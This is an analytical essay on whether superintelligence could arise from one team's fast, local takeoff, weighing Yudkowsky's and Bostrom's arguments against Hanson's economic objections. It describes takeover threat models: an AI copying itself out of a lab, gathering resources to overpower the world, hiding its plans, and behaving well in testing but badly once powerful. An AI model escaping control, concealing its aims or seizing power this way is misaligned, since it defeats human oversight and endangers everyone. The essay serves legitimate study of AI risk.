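# Superintelligence from one team's weekend experiment: the fast-takeoff scenario and the case for calling it a local market failure

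## The weekend scenario and the terms needed to judge it

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The best-known advocates of taking fast takeoff seriously are Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both have argued that a fast takeoff could start inside a single AI project and leave that project's system more powerful than everyone else combined.

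In the starkest version of the fast-takeoff scenario, a small team has an AI system that is about as good at AI research as the people who built it. On Friday evening, the team gives the system the job of improving its own software. The system finds a better design, and the improved system finds the next improvement sooner. By Saturday night, the researchers can no longer follow the changes. On Sunday, the system copies itself onto computers outside the laboratory, and by Monday morning it is beyond anyone's control. Nobody outside the laboratory knew about the experiment or agreed to it.

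The story relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if it produces rapid, self-reinforcing growth in ability. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. AI companies already use AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments on them, so by that standard recursive self-improvement has begun in a small way, though nobody has seen it produce superintelligence in a weekend.

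### Good's "unquestionably"

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team (Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

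The first part of Good's argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also, by definition, beats them at designing machines. But in saying "unquestionably", Good also assumes that the improvements keep coming and stay large. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, but the total gain never passes twenty points. Good also doesn't say how long a redesign takes, and it might be an afternoon or five years.

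In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that many people have since come to "question Good's unquestionable". He treats the size of the returns as an open problem, though he expects them to be large. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that fails in the weekend scenario.

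### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A weekend takeoff would be fast, near the longer end of that range.

The classes matter because the speed of a takeoff limits how people can respond. Governments have time during a slow takeoff to watch, argue, pass laws and repeal the bad ones, but in a fast one people can rely only on precautions already in place. Bostrom writes in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on the speed of takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A moderate takeoff is long enough for outsiders to notice but perhaps too short for them to agree on a response.

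Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one, a range much wider than a weekend. He based this on an equation that compares the effort spent on improving a system with the difficulty of improving it. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Yudkowsky's version of takeoff as lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Bostrom measures from human-level ability, so an AI that took ten years to reach that level and three days to go far beyond it would count as a fast takeoff. Someone who measured from the first useful research assistant would say the same process took ten years.

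So a person can believe in a frightening intelligence explosion without believing it would happen over a weekend. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of human-level AIs compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. On Bostrom's scale, an explosion that takes most of a year is a moderate takeoff.

Other authors use the same words for different lengths of time. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* calls improvement over months or years "slow", which Bostrom classes as moderate, and one online post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. When two people disagree about whether takeoff will be slow, it helps to first ask each of them how many days they expect it to take.

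### Hanson's local explosion

The clearest short account of the one-team story comes from a critic. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, set it out in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage. Hanson's typical case, which Hanson calls a local explosion, goes as follows:

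1. A single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the architecture of AI software and applies it to the system.
3. With that advantage, team and AI together quickly find several related innovations.
4. The AI becomes more effective than the entire rest of the world at some mix of two tasks, which are stealing resources and innovating to make itself smarter.
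5. It uses that edge to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy put together, and takes over.

All of this happens "within a space of days to months". Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) ("foom" is a nickname for the explosion) widens the range to hours to months and adds a second way the explosion could start. The team might not need a brilliant innovation if its system grew past some natural threshold, beyond which a larger system has abilities far out of proportion to its size.

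Hanson described this scenario in order to reject it, and likened it to the plot of a super-villain comic. Yudkowsky, who supports the fast-takeoff view, sketches an "extremely local takeoff" differently. In his version, there are relatively few leading projects, and they keep most of their research to themselves. One of them finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that the others lack. Its nearest competitor may be only seven days behind, but the leader's abilities rise so steeply near the end that this short lead becomes a large gap in ability. Yudkowsky does not list tiny starting resources as a condition; the project only needs to be first. He also presents the sketch as one end of a spectrum, though he leans towards that end.

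That matters when testing the scenario, because evidence that a handful of people in a basement could not bring it about is weaker evidence that a large company with a secret could not. The more extreme picture still has defenders. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects a "sharp localized takeoff" in which a far more powerful kind of AI, needing much less computing power, emerges suddenly into an unprepared world.

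### Speed, locality and suddenness

The weekend scenario combines three properties that can occur separately. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Locality is whether the growth happens inside one project or across the whole economy. Suddenness is whether ability jumps away from its earlier trend or rises steeply but continuously.

Hanson forecasts growth that is fast but not local. In his model of an economy where computers running emulated brains can do skilled human work, world output doubles every few months, compared with more than a decade at present. This would be a greater upheaval than any in economic history, but thousands of firms would grow at once, and no single team could use the growth to overpower the others. A rule against risky weekend experiments in laboratories would do nothing to prevent it. Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of general speedup from Good's explosion, in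 which minds design smarter minds.

Speed and suddenness are easier to confuse. Suppose the team's system doubles in ability every three hours from six on Friday evening to six on Monday morning. Over those sixty hours it doubles twenty times and improves about a millionfold, without a jump at any point. A researcher who kept an hourly log could predict Sunday's figures from Friday night's, but a manager who looked only on Friday and Monday would think the system had suddenly jumped in ability. *Takeoff* treats the smoothness of progress as a measure of surprise, and points out that a fast takeoff can be smooth and a slow one can contain jumps.

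Locality does not require a discontinuity either. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* attributes to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo a scenario in which one project gets massively ahead without one. The project might turn a small lead into a large one, or invest far more than its rivals. If its lead became large enough for it to dominate the world, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

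People conflate the three partly because they support one another in Bostrom's book. According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, the book's case that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on a discontinuous jump in that system's abilities. A jump would leave competitors no time to copy whatever caused it. But the claims are separate, and any one of them could be false on its own. Martin and Eth (2021) treat the feedback loop, the jump and the speed as separate questions in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*.

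### Externality, market failure and coordination failure

If the weekend experiment went wrong, most of the people harmed would have had no part in the decision to run it, and economists have terms for this kind of harm.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who take no part in it. If a bakery's machines wake the neighbours at four in the morning, their lost sleep is an externality of the baker's business with customers. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a post that applies economic reasoning to AI risk, uses a noisy bakery to argue that when so few people are involved, they can negotiate. The neighbours might pay for quieter machines, or the baker might pay them for the disturbance. An externality is therefore a reason to expect a problem, but the people involved can sometimes solve it themselves.

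A market failure occurs when private incentives lead to a worse result for society than was available. Suppose a factory discharges waste into a river. A filter would cost the owner $10,000 a year, and the waste costs the people who fish downstream $50,000 a year. Everyone could be better off if those people paid for the filter. But there are hundreds of them, and each hopes the others will pay, so they cannot make the deal, the waste keeps flowing, and the externality becomes a market failure.

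In a coordination failure, several parties each act sensibly given what the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had agreed. At a stadium the front row stands up to see better, so the second row has to stand, and then the third. Soon everyone has roughly the view they had before, and sore legs. (Some economists keep the term for cases in which the better arrangement would hold by itself once people reached it. The wider sense also takes in cases like the stadium, where someone would always be tempted to stand up again.)

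A local market failure is a market failure that arises from one team's own decision and would exist even if the team had no rivals. The phrase is not an established term in economics. "Local" refers to where the decision is made, not to how far the harm spreads. In the weekend scenario the whole world bears the risk of one team's decision, whereas the bakery's noise reaches only the neighbours.

Asking what the team would do on Friday if it had no rival laboratories distinguishes a local market failure from other explanations. It is a local market failure if the team would still run the experiment because it would get the profit and fame while most of the possible harm would fall on strangers. If the team would rather spend another year on safety tests, and starts on Friday only because it fears a competitor will start on Saturday, the problem is a coordination failure, or race. The team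 might also sincerely but wrongly believe the experiment is harmless. In that case its incentives could be sound and its judgment at fault, since a system beyond anyone's control on Monday would threaten the team too, and a team that understood the danger might stop for its own sake.

All of these readings depend on the technical story holding up, because the size of the externality depends on locality. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson compares an AI that stops obeying a firm's investors with a coup by the firm's managers. Owners already guard against coups, the loss falls mainly on them, and "we don't see much of an externality". The comparison works only if the rest of the world can contain one rogue firm, so the first question is whether a single team could outgrow everyone else. The second is whether self-improvement accelerates or each gain comes harder than the last. If it accelerates,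 the third is whether enough rounds of it fit into days. Only then does it make sense to ask whether the weekend would be the failure of a team gambling with other people's lives, of rivals who could not agree to wait, or of researchers who misread the danger to everyone, including themselves.

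## Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom think one project could become superintelligent in days

Yudkowsky made the case for a fast, local takeoff in two main places. In late 2008 he argued it out with Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and in 2013 he came back to it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Bostrom's version fills two chapters of *Superintelligence*. They emphasise different things but share a skeleton, which neither of them set out in quite this form:

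1. AI research is an intellectual task, so an AI that matches human researchers at intellectual tasks can do it.
2. People can copy an AI, speed it up and edit it, and they can do none of these to a human researcher.
3. What the AI gains from this research makes it better at the research.
4. Further gains do not get harder to find so quickly that the process stalls.
5. The first project to cross the threshold into self-sustaining improvement keeps its lead.

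If all five hold, one project ends up with a superintelligence while nobody else has one, but they don't determine how long this takes. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace wrote out Bostrom's chapter as ten steps, adding the assumptions it seemed to need. In the last step, human-level AI becomes superintelligent within "minutes to years". For that to happen in a weekend, each round of improvement would also have to be very short.

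The premise about AI research is the least controversial and is more or less Good's. Yudkowsky thinks Good set the bar too high, because an AI only has to be good at building AI to start an explosion, not better than every human at everything. As an upper limit on the ability needed, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that thinks like the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and with many lines of thought running at once. If that machine couldn't design something better than itself, humans couldn't either. He guesses that the real threshold is well below this, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or a grasp of computer science. Natural selection did have many attempts, however, between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms by one rough estimate he cites.

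### Copies, speed and edits

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor running at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book, AI scientists who thought a million times faster than humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. In the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, they would make nearly 7,000 years of progress.

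Much of the weekend scenario's plausibility comes from calculations like this one. But the millionfold figure is Bostrom's estimate of what physics allows, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast for the first human-level AI. A program may need billions of clock cycles to finish one thought, so a chip's clock rate isn't the program's thinking speed. MIRI also granted that some breakthroughs might need a particle accelerator, in which case the time needed to build one could matter more than how fast the AI thinks.

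Software can be copied onto whatever hardware is available, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. A new human researcher takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate. Bostrom adds that a billion copies could pool their knowledge every hour, and that copies with a shared goal would avoid much of the friction of human organisations. Software is also easier to edit. Someone studying a simulated brain could add neurons to one region, see whether it helped, and undo the change if it didn't.

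Yudkowsky thinks copying is the least important of these advantages. He roughly ranks the size and speed of minds above their number, and the quality of their design highest. Ten chimpanzees can't replace one human scientist, and he doubts that any number could. He found Hanson's model of an economy full of copied human brains oddly conservative because it left out larger, faster and better-designed minds. Hanson answered that people have a great deal of data about how human minds work and almost none about the alternatives.

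### Feeding the gains back in

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a seemingly ordinary programming job could let an AI improve itself. Suppose someone asks a capable AI to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories than some existing method. If the AI's own memory uses that method, it can install the improvement in itself and begin its next job with a better memory. The AI has then taken over the design of its mind from its human programmers, whose own minds were designed by natural selection. For Bostrom's purposes, it doesn't matter whether the AI rewrites its own code or designs a successor.

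One common reply is that humanity has been improving itself this way for millennia, since farming fed more inventors, who improved farming. Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge builds on knowledge, but he points out that the inventors' brains stayed roughly the same throughout.

Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows in a straight line, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, it grows exponentially. In mathematical terms, progress that depended only on time, y = f(t), becomes progress whose speed depends on how much there has been so far, dy/dt = f(y). In *Hard Takeoff*, another post in the series, he wrote that he didn't believe any such equation could predict a real AI's progress numerically, since he expected it to be full of jumps, bottlenecks and lucky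 finds. He used the equation to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue.

Chip designers already use computers to design chips, so a feedback loop of sorts exists. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, also from the 2008 series, contains a test of how strong that loop is. The test is to consider how much chip progress would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from ten years earlier, or if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future. If it would barely change either way, the loop is weak and most of the progress comes from somewhere else. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer the question for Intel. The same test applies to an AI laboratory, and the fast-takeoff view requires progress there to depend very strongly on the quality of the AI doing the work.

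### The pile in the rackets court

Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He uses the first nuclear reactor to show why small differences in these returns could matter so much.

In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues tested a pile of uranium and graphite bricks they had built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each old one, is below 1, and grows on its own if k is above 1. Fermi had worked out roughly how many layers of bricks would bring k above 1. His team built to that height with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then drew one rod out in small steps.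 After each step but the last, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

For that pile k was 1.0006. At 0.9994 the chain reaction would have died out. As the rod came out, k rose smoothly, but the pile's behaviour changed completely at 1.

The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, as fragments of the split atoms decay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so each generation's growth depended on them. Fourteen doublings in twenty-eight minutes is growth of about 16,000-fold. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that appear at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown by the same amount in less than a second and a half.

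Yudkowsky expects an explosive AI to be like that faster reaction. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be more like the slower one, whereas an AI that rewrote its code or rented more computers could use its gains almost immediately. In a footnote, he compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the returns are reinvested every hour, the second investment grows more than 6,000-fold over the year.

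Yudkowsky says of the comparison with Fermi's pile that "no argument by analogy is intended". The pile shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, so steady and unremarkable progress in AI wouldn't rule out an explosion later, but it doesn't show that an AI's k ever gets above 1. In his account, self-improvement fizzles if k is below 1, because each round adds less than the one before. If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, like that of the world economy. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, there is an explosion. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate which case he was in, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds that well.

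### What human evolution suggests

The argument needs some reason to think that the gains will continue, and Yudkowsky looks for it in the history of the human brain. Natural selection worked on the brains of human ancestors for millions of years by the same crude method of mutation and survival. If better brains became drastically harder to find as they improved, progress should have slowed sharply, but he sees no sign that it did. Brain size over time looks to him like a straight line or a curve bending gently upwards, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain also didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware, since it is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

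He also draws an inference from the brain's energy use, which is around 20 per cent of the body's total. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, the brain could have evolved to be smaller, and would have done so if more thinking had stopped being useful. Because it grew instead, he infers that extra intelligence must have remained worth the energy it required, and that extra brain tissue must have kept supplying it.

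Yudkowsky uses population genetics to answer the objection that improvements to the brain may have become much harder to find, while competition between humans came to depend so heavily on brains that selection pressure rose a thousandfold and hid the slowdown. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. With a 3 per cent advantage and half a million individuals, that is a 6 per cent chance and about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the mutation would take a hundred times as long to spread and would almost certainly vanish first. So if each improvement to the brain had become nearly worthless, evolution would have stopped producing them.

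Yudkowsky takes another objection more seriously. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, reached the Moon, but much of the credit belongs to speech and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. That might be a one-time gain with nothing comparable left to find. He replies that people may have barely begun to exploit the sharing of knowledge, since they still can't transfer a complete skill from one person to another as two copies of a program could.

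This evidence suggests only that the search for better brains didn't become hopeless on the way up to human level. There is no fossil record beyond that level, so he relies on there being no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past it. He also has to assume that engineers improving software face a difficulty curve no worse than evolution's. From there he expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to improve rapidly, with little chance of anything in between. Economists have since tried to measure directly whether AI research has been getting harder.

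### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom puts the same question in the form of a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom compares the way recalcitrance can change to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. An explosion can therefore happen because effort rises, resistance falls, or both.

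Bostrom expects effort to rise in either case. When an AI first reaches human level, people still do most of the work on it, and a promising result attracts more researchers and money. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does. Grace uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary product is from that point. If Google makes searching 10 per cent faster and its staff spend half a per cent of their day searching, Google's own work speeds up by 0.05 per cent. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to have a large effect.

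Beyond the crossover, Bostrom's fraction becomes a proper equation. Let I be the system's intelligence, and suppose that it does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals I. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then

dI/dt = I/k

and I grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. It doubles every 0.69k units of time, for ever.

Now suppose that the system also gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that recalcitrance is k/I. Dividing by k/I gives

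dI/dt = I²/k

which behaves very differently. Under this rule the quantity 1/I falls at a steady rate of 1/k. If intelligence starts at I₀, then 1/I starts at 1/I₀ and reaches zero at time k/I₀, and when 1/I is zero, I is infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With a starting intelligence of 1 and a k of 10, measuring time in days, the two cases compare as follows.

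| Day | Intelligence if recalcitrance is constant | Intelligence if recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |

The exponential system needs another two months to reach 1,000. The other one is there by day 9.99.

The I²/k version simplifies Bostrom's example, in which people keep contributing a constant effort c and the equation is dI/dt = (c + I)I. He sets the numbers so that, before the AI contributes much, its ability doubles every eighteen months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. After the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the curve becomes infinite eighteen months after the crossover. The most explosive case he works out in numbers therefore lasts a year and a half, which he classifies as a moderate takeoff. For the same equation to produce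 a takeoff in days, the starting doubling time must be much shorter. Bostrom thinks it might be, and mentions doubling times of seconds in some scenarios, but the starting doubling time is an input to the equation and can't be derived from it.

Nothing real becomes infinite, and Bostrom says that physical limits would stop the growth earlier. Ord adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a curve of this kind is impossible unless the time needed for each round of improvement also shrinks rapidly towards zero. Davis made the more basic objection that the whole approach treats intelligence as one number that can rise without limit. MIRI replied that Bostrom meant the equations only as illustrations, and that the argument works as well with "programming ability" in place of "intelligence". That seems fair, but an AI might become very good at programming while its grasp of physics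 or of people lagged behind, and the scenario requires it to be good at those too.

### Overhangs

Bostrom suggests that an AI could become easier to improve just as it reaches human level, mainly because useful resources may have built up that it couldn't exploit before. He calls such a stockpile an overhang.

A hardware overhang exists if, when someone writes human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run many copies of it or to run it very fast. A system that fits on one personal computer could be expanded by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, with no new ideas needed. One that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up. A content overhang is a store of knowledge that the AI hasn't yet absorbed. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library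 of Congress and knows more than any human who has ever lived.

In 2014, Grace asked why the machine in that example, if it could read so quickly, would not have read most of the internet on its way to becoming that clever. Her doubt has held up well, since developers now train language models on much of the public internet long before the models match human experts, and most of this overhang has gone. She had the same doubt about hardware, because a project that could get better results by buying more computers would presumably have bought them already. But a different hardware overhang remains. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so once training ends, the same machines can run a great many copies.

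Bostrom also considered an AI that lacks only one key insight and leaps past human level in one step when that insight comes. Grace thought this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology. Bostrom conceded that nobody yet knows how hard it is to improve an AI's intelligence near human level.

### Why Bostrom expects a single winner

To judge whether one project would win, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with a typical lead. He estimated that the runners-up in six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, were about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months behind. If a takeoff lasts three days, even a one-month lead is ten times as long as the leader needs, so its system would finish before the next project's had started.

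A longer takeoff could have the same result. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes in month twelve, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill some way apart, with the gap widening once the one in front goes over the top.

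Leaders usually lose ground because others copy them. Bostrom accepts this but thinks that an AI would leak less than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. Yudkowsky's comparison is with the human species. Countries borrow one another's inventions, so no country stays far ahead for long, but improvements in human genes never spread to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees never caught up. He expects AI projects to be more like species than countries, each with code that is of little use to the others. (Hanson expects the reverse. The success of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their improvements, moved Yudkowsky some way towards him.)

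A single project would still have to match the combined brainpower of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thinks this is easier than it sounds because most people aren't scientists, most scientists work on something else, and those who do work on the relevant problem duplicate each other's efforts and explain their ideas slowly, in words. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could therefore buy enough computing power to compete. He gives no figure for this, though much of the argument depends on it.

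Both men allow that the winning project could be large. Bostrom doesn't rule out a lone hacker, and he says a small team has a better chance if the final step is a simple idea built on published work. But he expects governments to take over any project they believe is close to a takeoff, provided they notice in time. The leading project also might not use its advantage to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to rule the world with them. People and governments rarely risk everything they have for a chance of getting much more, but Bostrom worries that an AI's goals might not make it as cautious.

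### Whether the danger needs a jump within days

In 2008 Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By 2013 he was less committed to that timescale, and wrote that the period before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its central argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. Companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system will end up with. A superintelligence with goals other than human welfare would use the world for its own ends, and people couldn't stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree to halt the work worldwide.

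That reasoning would apply just as well if superintelligence arrived after ten years of steady progress at several companies. It depends on AI reaching a point where it is strong enough to defeat humanity before anyone has solved the problem of its goals, and that point exists however slow the progress is. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that people would probably get only one chance to build something smarter than themselves that cared about what they care about.

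Speed still affects the odds, because a weekend leaves researchers no time to learn from mistakes made with weaker systems. It also leaves the decision to one team, whereas investors, customers, rivals and governments would all have had a part in it if the approach had taken ten years. So someone can fully accept the 2025 book's warning and still doubt that the danger comes from a single laboratory's experiment.

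## Whether one team could outrun the rest of the world

A project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources must grow faster than the rest of the world to overtake it. In the weekend scenario the project grows by innovating, so for a time it has to out-innovate everyone else combined. Hanson has been asking since 2008 how it could do that. In 2011 he and Yudkowsky debated the point in person at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

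### The blacksmith who forged an industry

Hanson takes intelligence to be ability averaged over a great many mental tasks. The brain handles those tasks by combining specialised modules, and programmers have spent about seventy years building libraries of software modules that work in a similar way. If that is right, intelligence can't be improved in a single place, and a system far better than people at nearly everything would need better versions of thousands of modules.

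In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson draws on economists' research into innovation to explain where better modules come from. That research attributes most of the value of innovation to many small improvements. Improvements that are both powerful and widely useful are rare, and they usually depend on many small supporting ones. A team that finds something better also tends to sell access to it, which pays for the team's next project and gives everyone else access to the improvement.

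A team that does one-thousandth of the world's AI research would need researchers about a thousand times as productive as everyone else's to keep pace with the rest of the world. Better tools could make them more productive, but if outsiders can buy or copy the same tools, they speed up too and the ratio doesn't change. The team could keep its tools secret, but it would lose the income from selling them, which might have helped it grow. Hanson also doesn't count the general advantages of software, such as speed and easy copying, as an advantage for one team, because every AI team has them.

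In 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it has something to do with iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the town square and orders everyone to bow. Real industry needed thousands of sites, inventions and people. Hanson thinks one project is equally unlikely to invent superintelligence.

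The blacksmith analogy illustrates Hanson's view but does little to support it, since the dispute is over whether intelligence resembles industry in this respect. One company can own an AI system and copy it with all its modules, which no blacksmith could do with a steel industry.

In one of the 2008 posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its own tools, in secret, until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had foreseen much of the future, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his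 funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied, much as he had about farming, that the mouse didn't change its inventor's brain, so very little of what Engelbart's team produced fed back into its ability to invent. That seems fair about Engelbart, but it doesn't explain why the feedback would be so much stronger inside one AI project than in all the others.

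### Nine conditions under eight letters

Hanson set out what the scenario requires in *Foom Liability* (2023), a post that proposes making AI owners pay heavily for near misses. He labels the conditions a to h but uses "a" twice, so there are nine:

- (a) People give an AI system the task of improving itself.
- (a, again) It finds an innovation that stays secret.
- (b) The innovation is huge.
- (c) It helps with a very wide range of tasks.
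- (d) It keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude of ability.
- (e) The AI becomes an agent, meaning a system that acts on goals of its own.
- (f) Those goals and actions are wide in scope.
- (g) The AI's values change radically as it grows.
- (h) Its owners notice nothing alarming, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist them.

The scenario looks improbable because all nine conditions must hold. If they were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, all nine would hold about once in 500 cases. Even at 90 per cent each, the chance would be 39 per cent.

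But the conditions affect one another. Three of them describe the same discovery, which must be huge, broad and long-lasting, and a discovery about how to learn in general would probably be huge because it was broad. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a huge discovery is 10 per cent, that a huge one has an 80 per cent chance of being broad, and that a huge, broad one has a 60 per cent chance of continuing to pay off. The chance of all three is then 4.8 per cent. Treating them as three separate 10 per cent chances would give 0.1 per cent. The first condition, that AI is used to improve AI, hardly lowers the odds, because AI companies now routinely do this.

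The condition about changing values is also weaker than it looks, because a system whose goals were wrong from the start wouldn't need to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this case in their 2025 book. Hanson defines values as whatever best explains an AI's choices, so he might say a system's values had changed if it behaved well in testing and badly once it was powerful. But under that definition, meeting the condition requires no further unlikely event.

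The length of the list therefore matters little compared with how likely the hardest conditions are, given the rest. The first five conditions describe how one project pulls ahead and the other four how it turns dangerous, and the two groups need different kinds of defence. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's blog post from 2023, mixes the two groups in its answer to a similar list of Hanson's. It argues that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch, would find it easy to coordinate its own parts, and would need only a small modification to become an agent. Hanson replied in the comments that the AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it wasn't superintelligent at that stage.

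Another commenter had a better explanation for the owners' failure. Developers at the time had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing to automatically stop a training run when a system passed some threshold, so they might overlook the growth for ordinary reasons. That makes the last condition believable without a superintelligence. The locality premise depends on one team finding a huge, broad innovation and keeping it to itself, and nobody in the exchange gave a comparable reason to expect that.

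Hanson also expects near misses to be much more common than the full disaster. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but have abilities too narrow to do much harm. If he is right, the world would probably get some warnings first. The weekend scenario requires that the first AI to make such an attempt be strong enough to succeed.

### What the chimpanzees missed

Yudkowsky's main evidence that one group can leave the rest behind is the human species. Chimpanzees have no science, no cities and no part in the human economy. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he imagines two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and argue about whether the new "hominids" will amount to anything. The sceptic makes a sensible but mistaken argument that, because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominids' genome, they should do about 95 per cent as well at anything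 hominids can do, and that the two species will trade ideas to their mutual benefit.

Human brains are larger than chimpanzees' but built on much the same plan. Yudkowsky took this to mean that a modest change in a mind's design can have an enormous effect on what it can do. He admitted that the parable was an analogy and proved nothing by itself, but he meant it to show how absurd the truth would have sounded beforehand.

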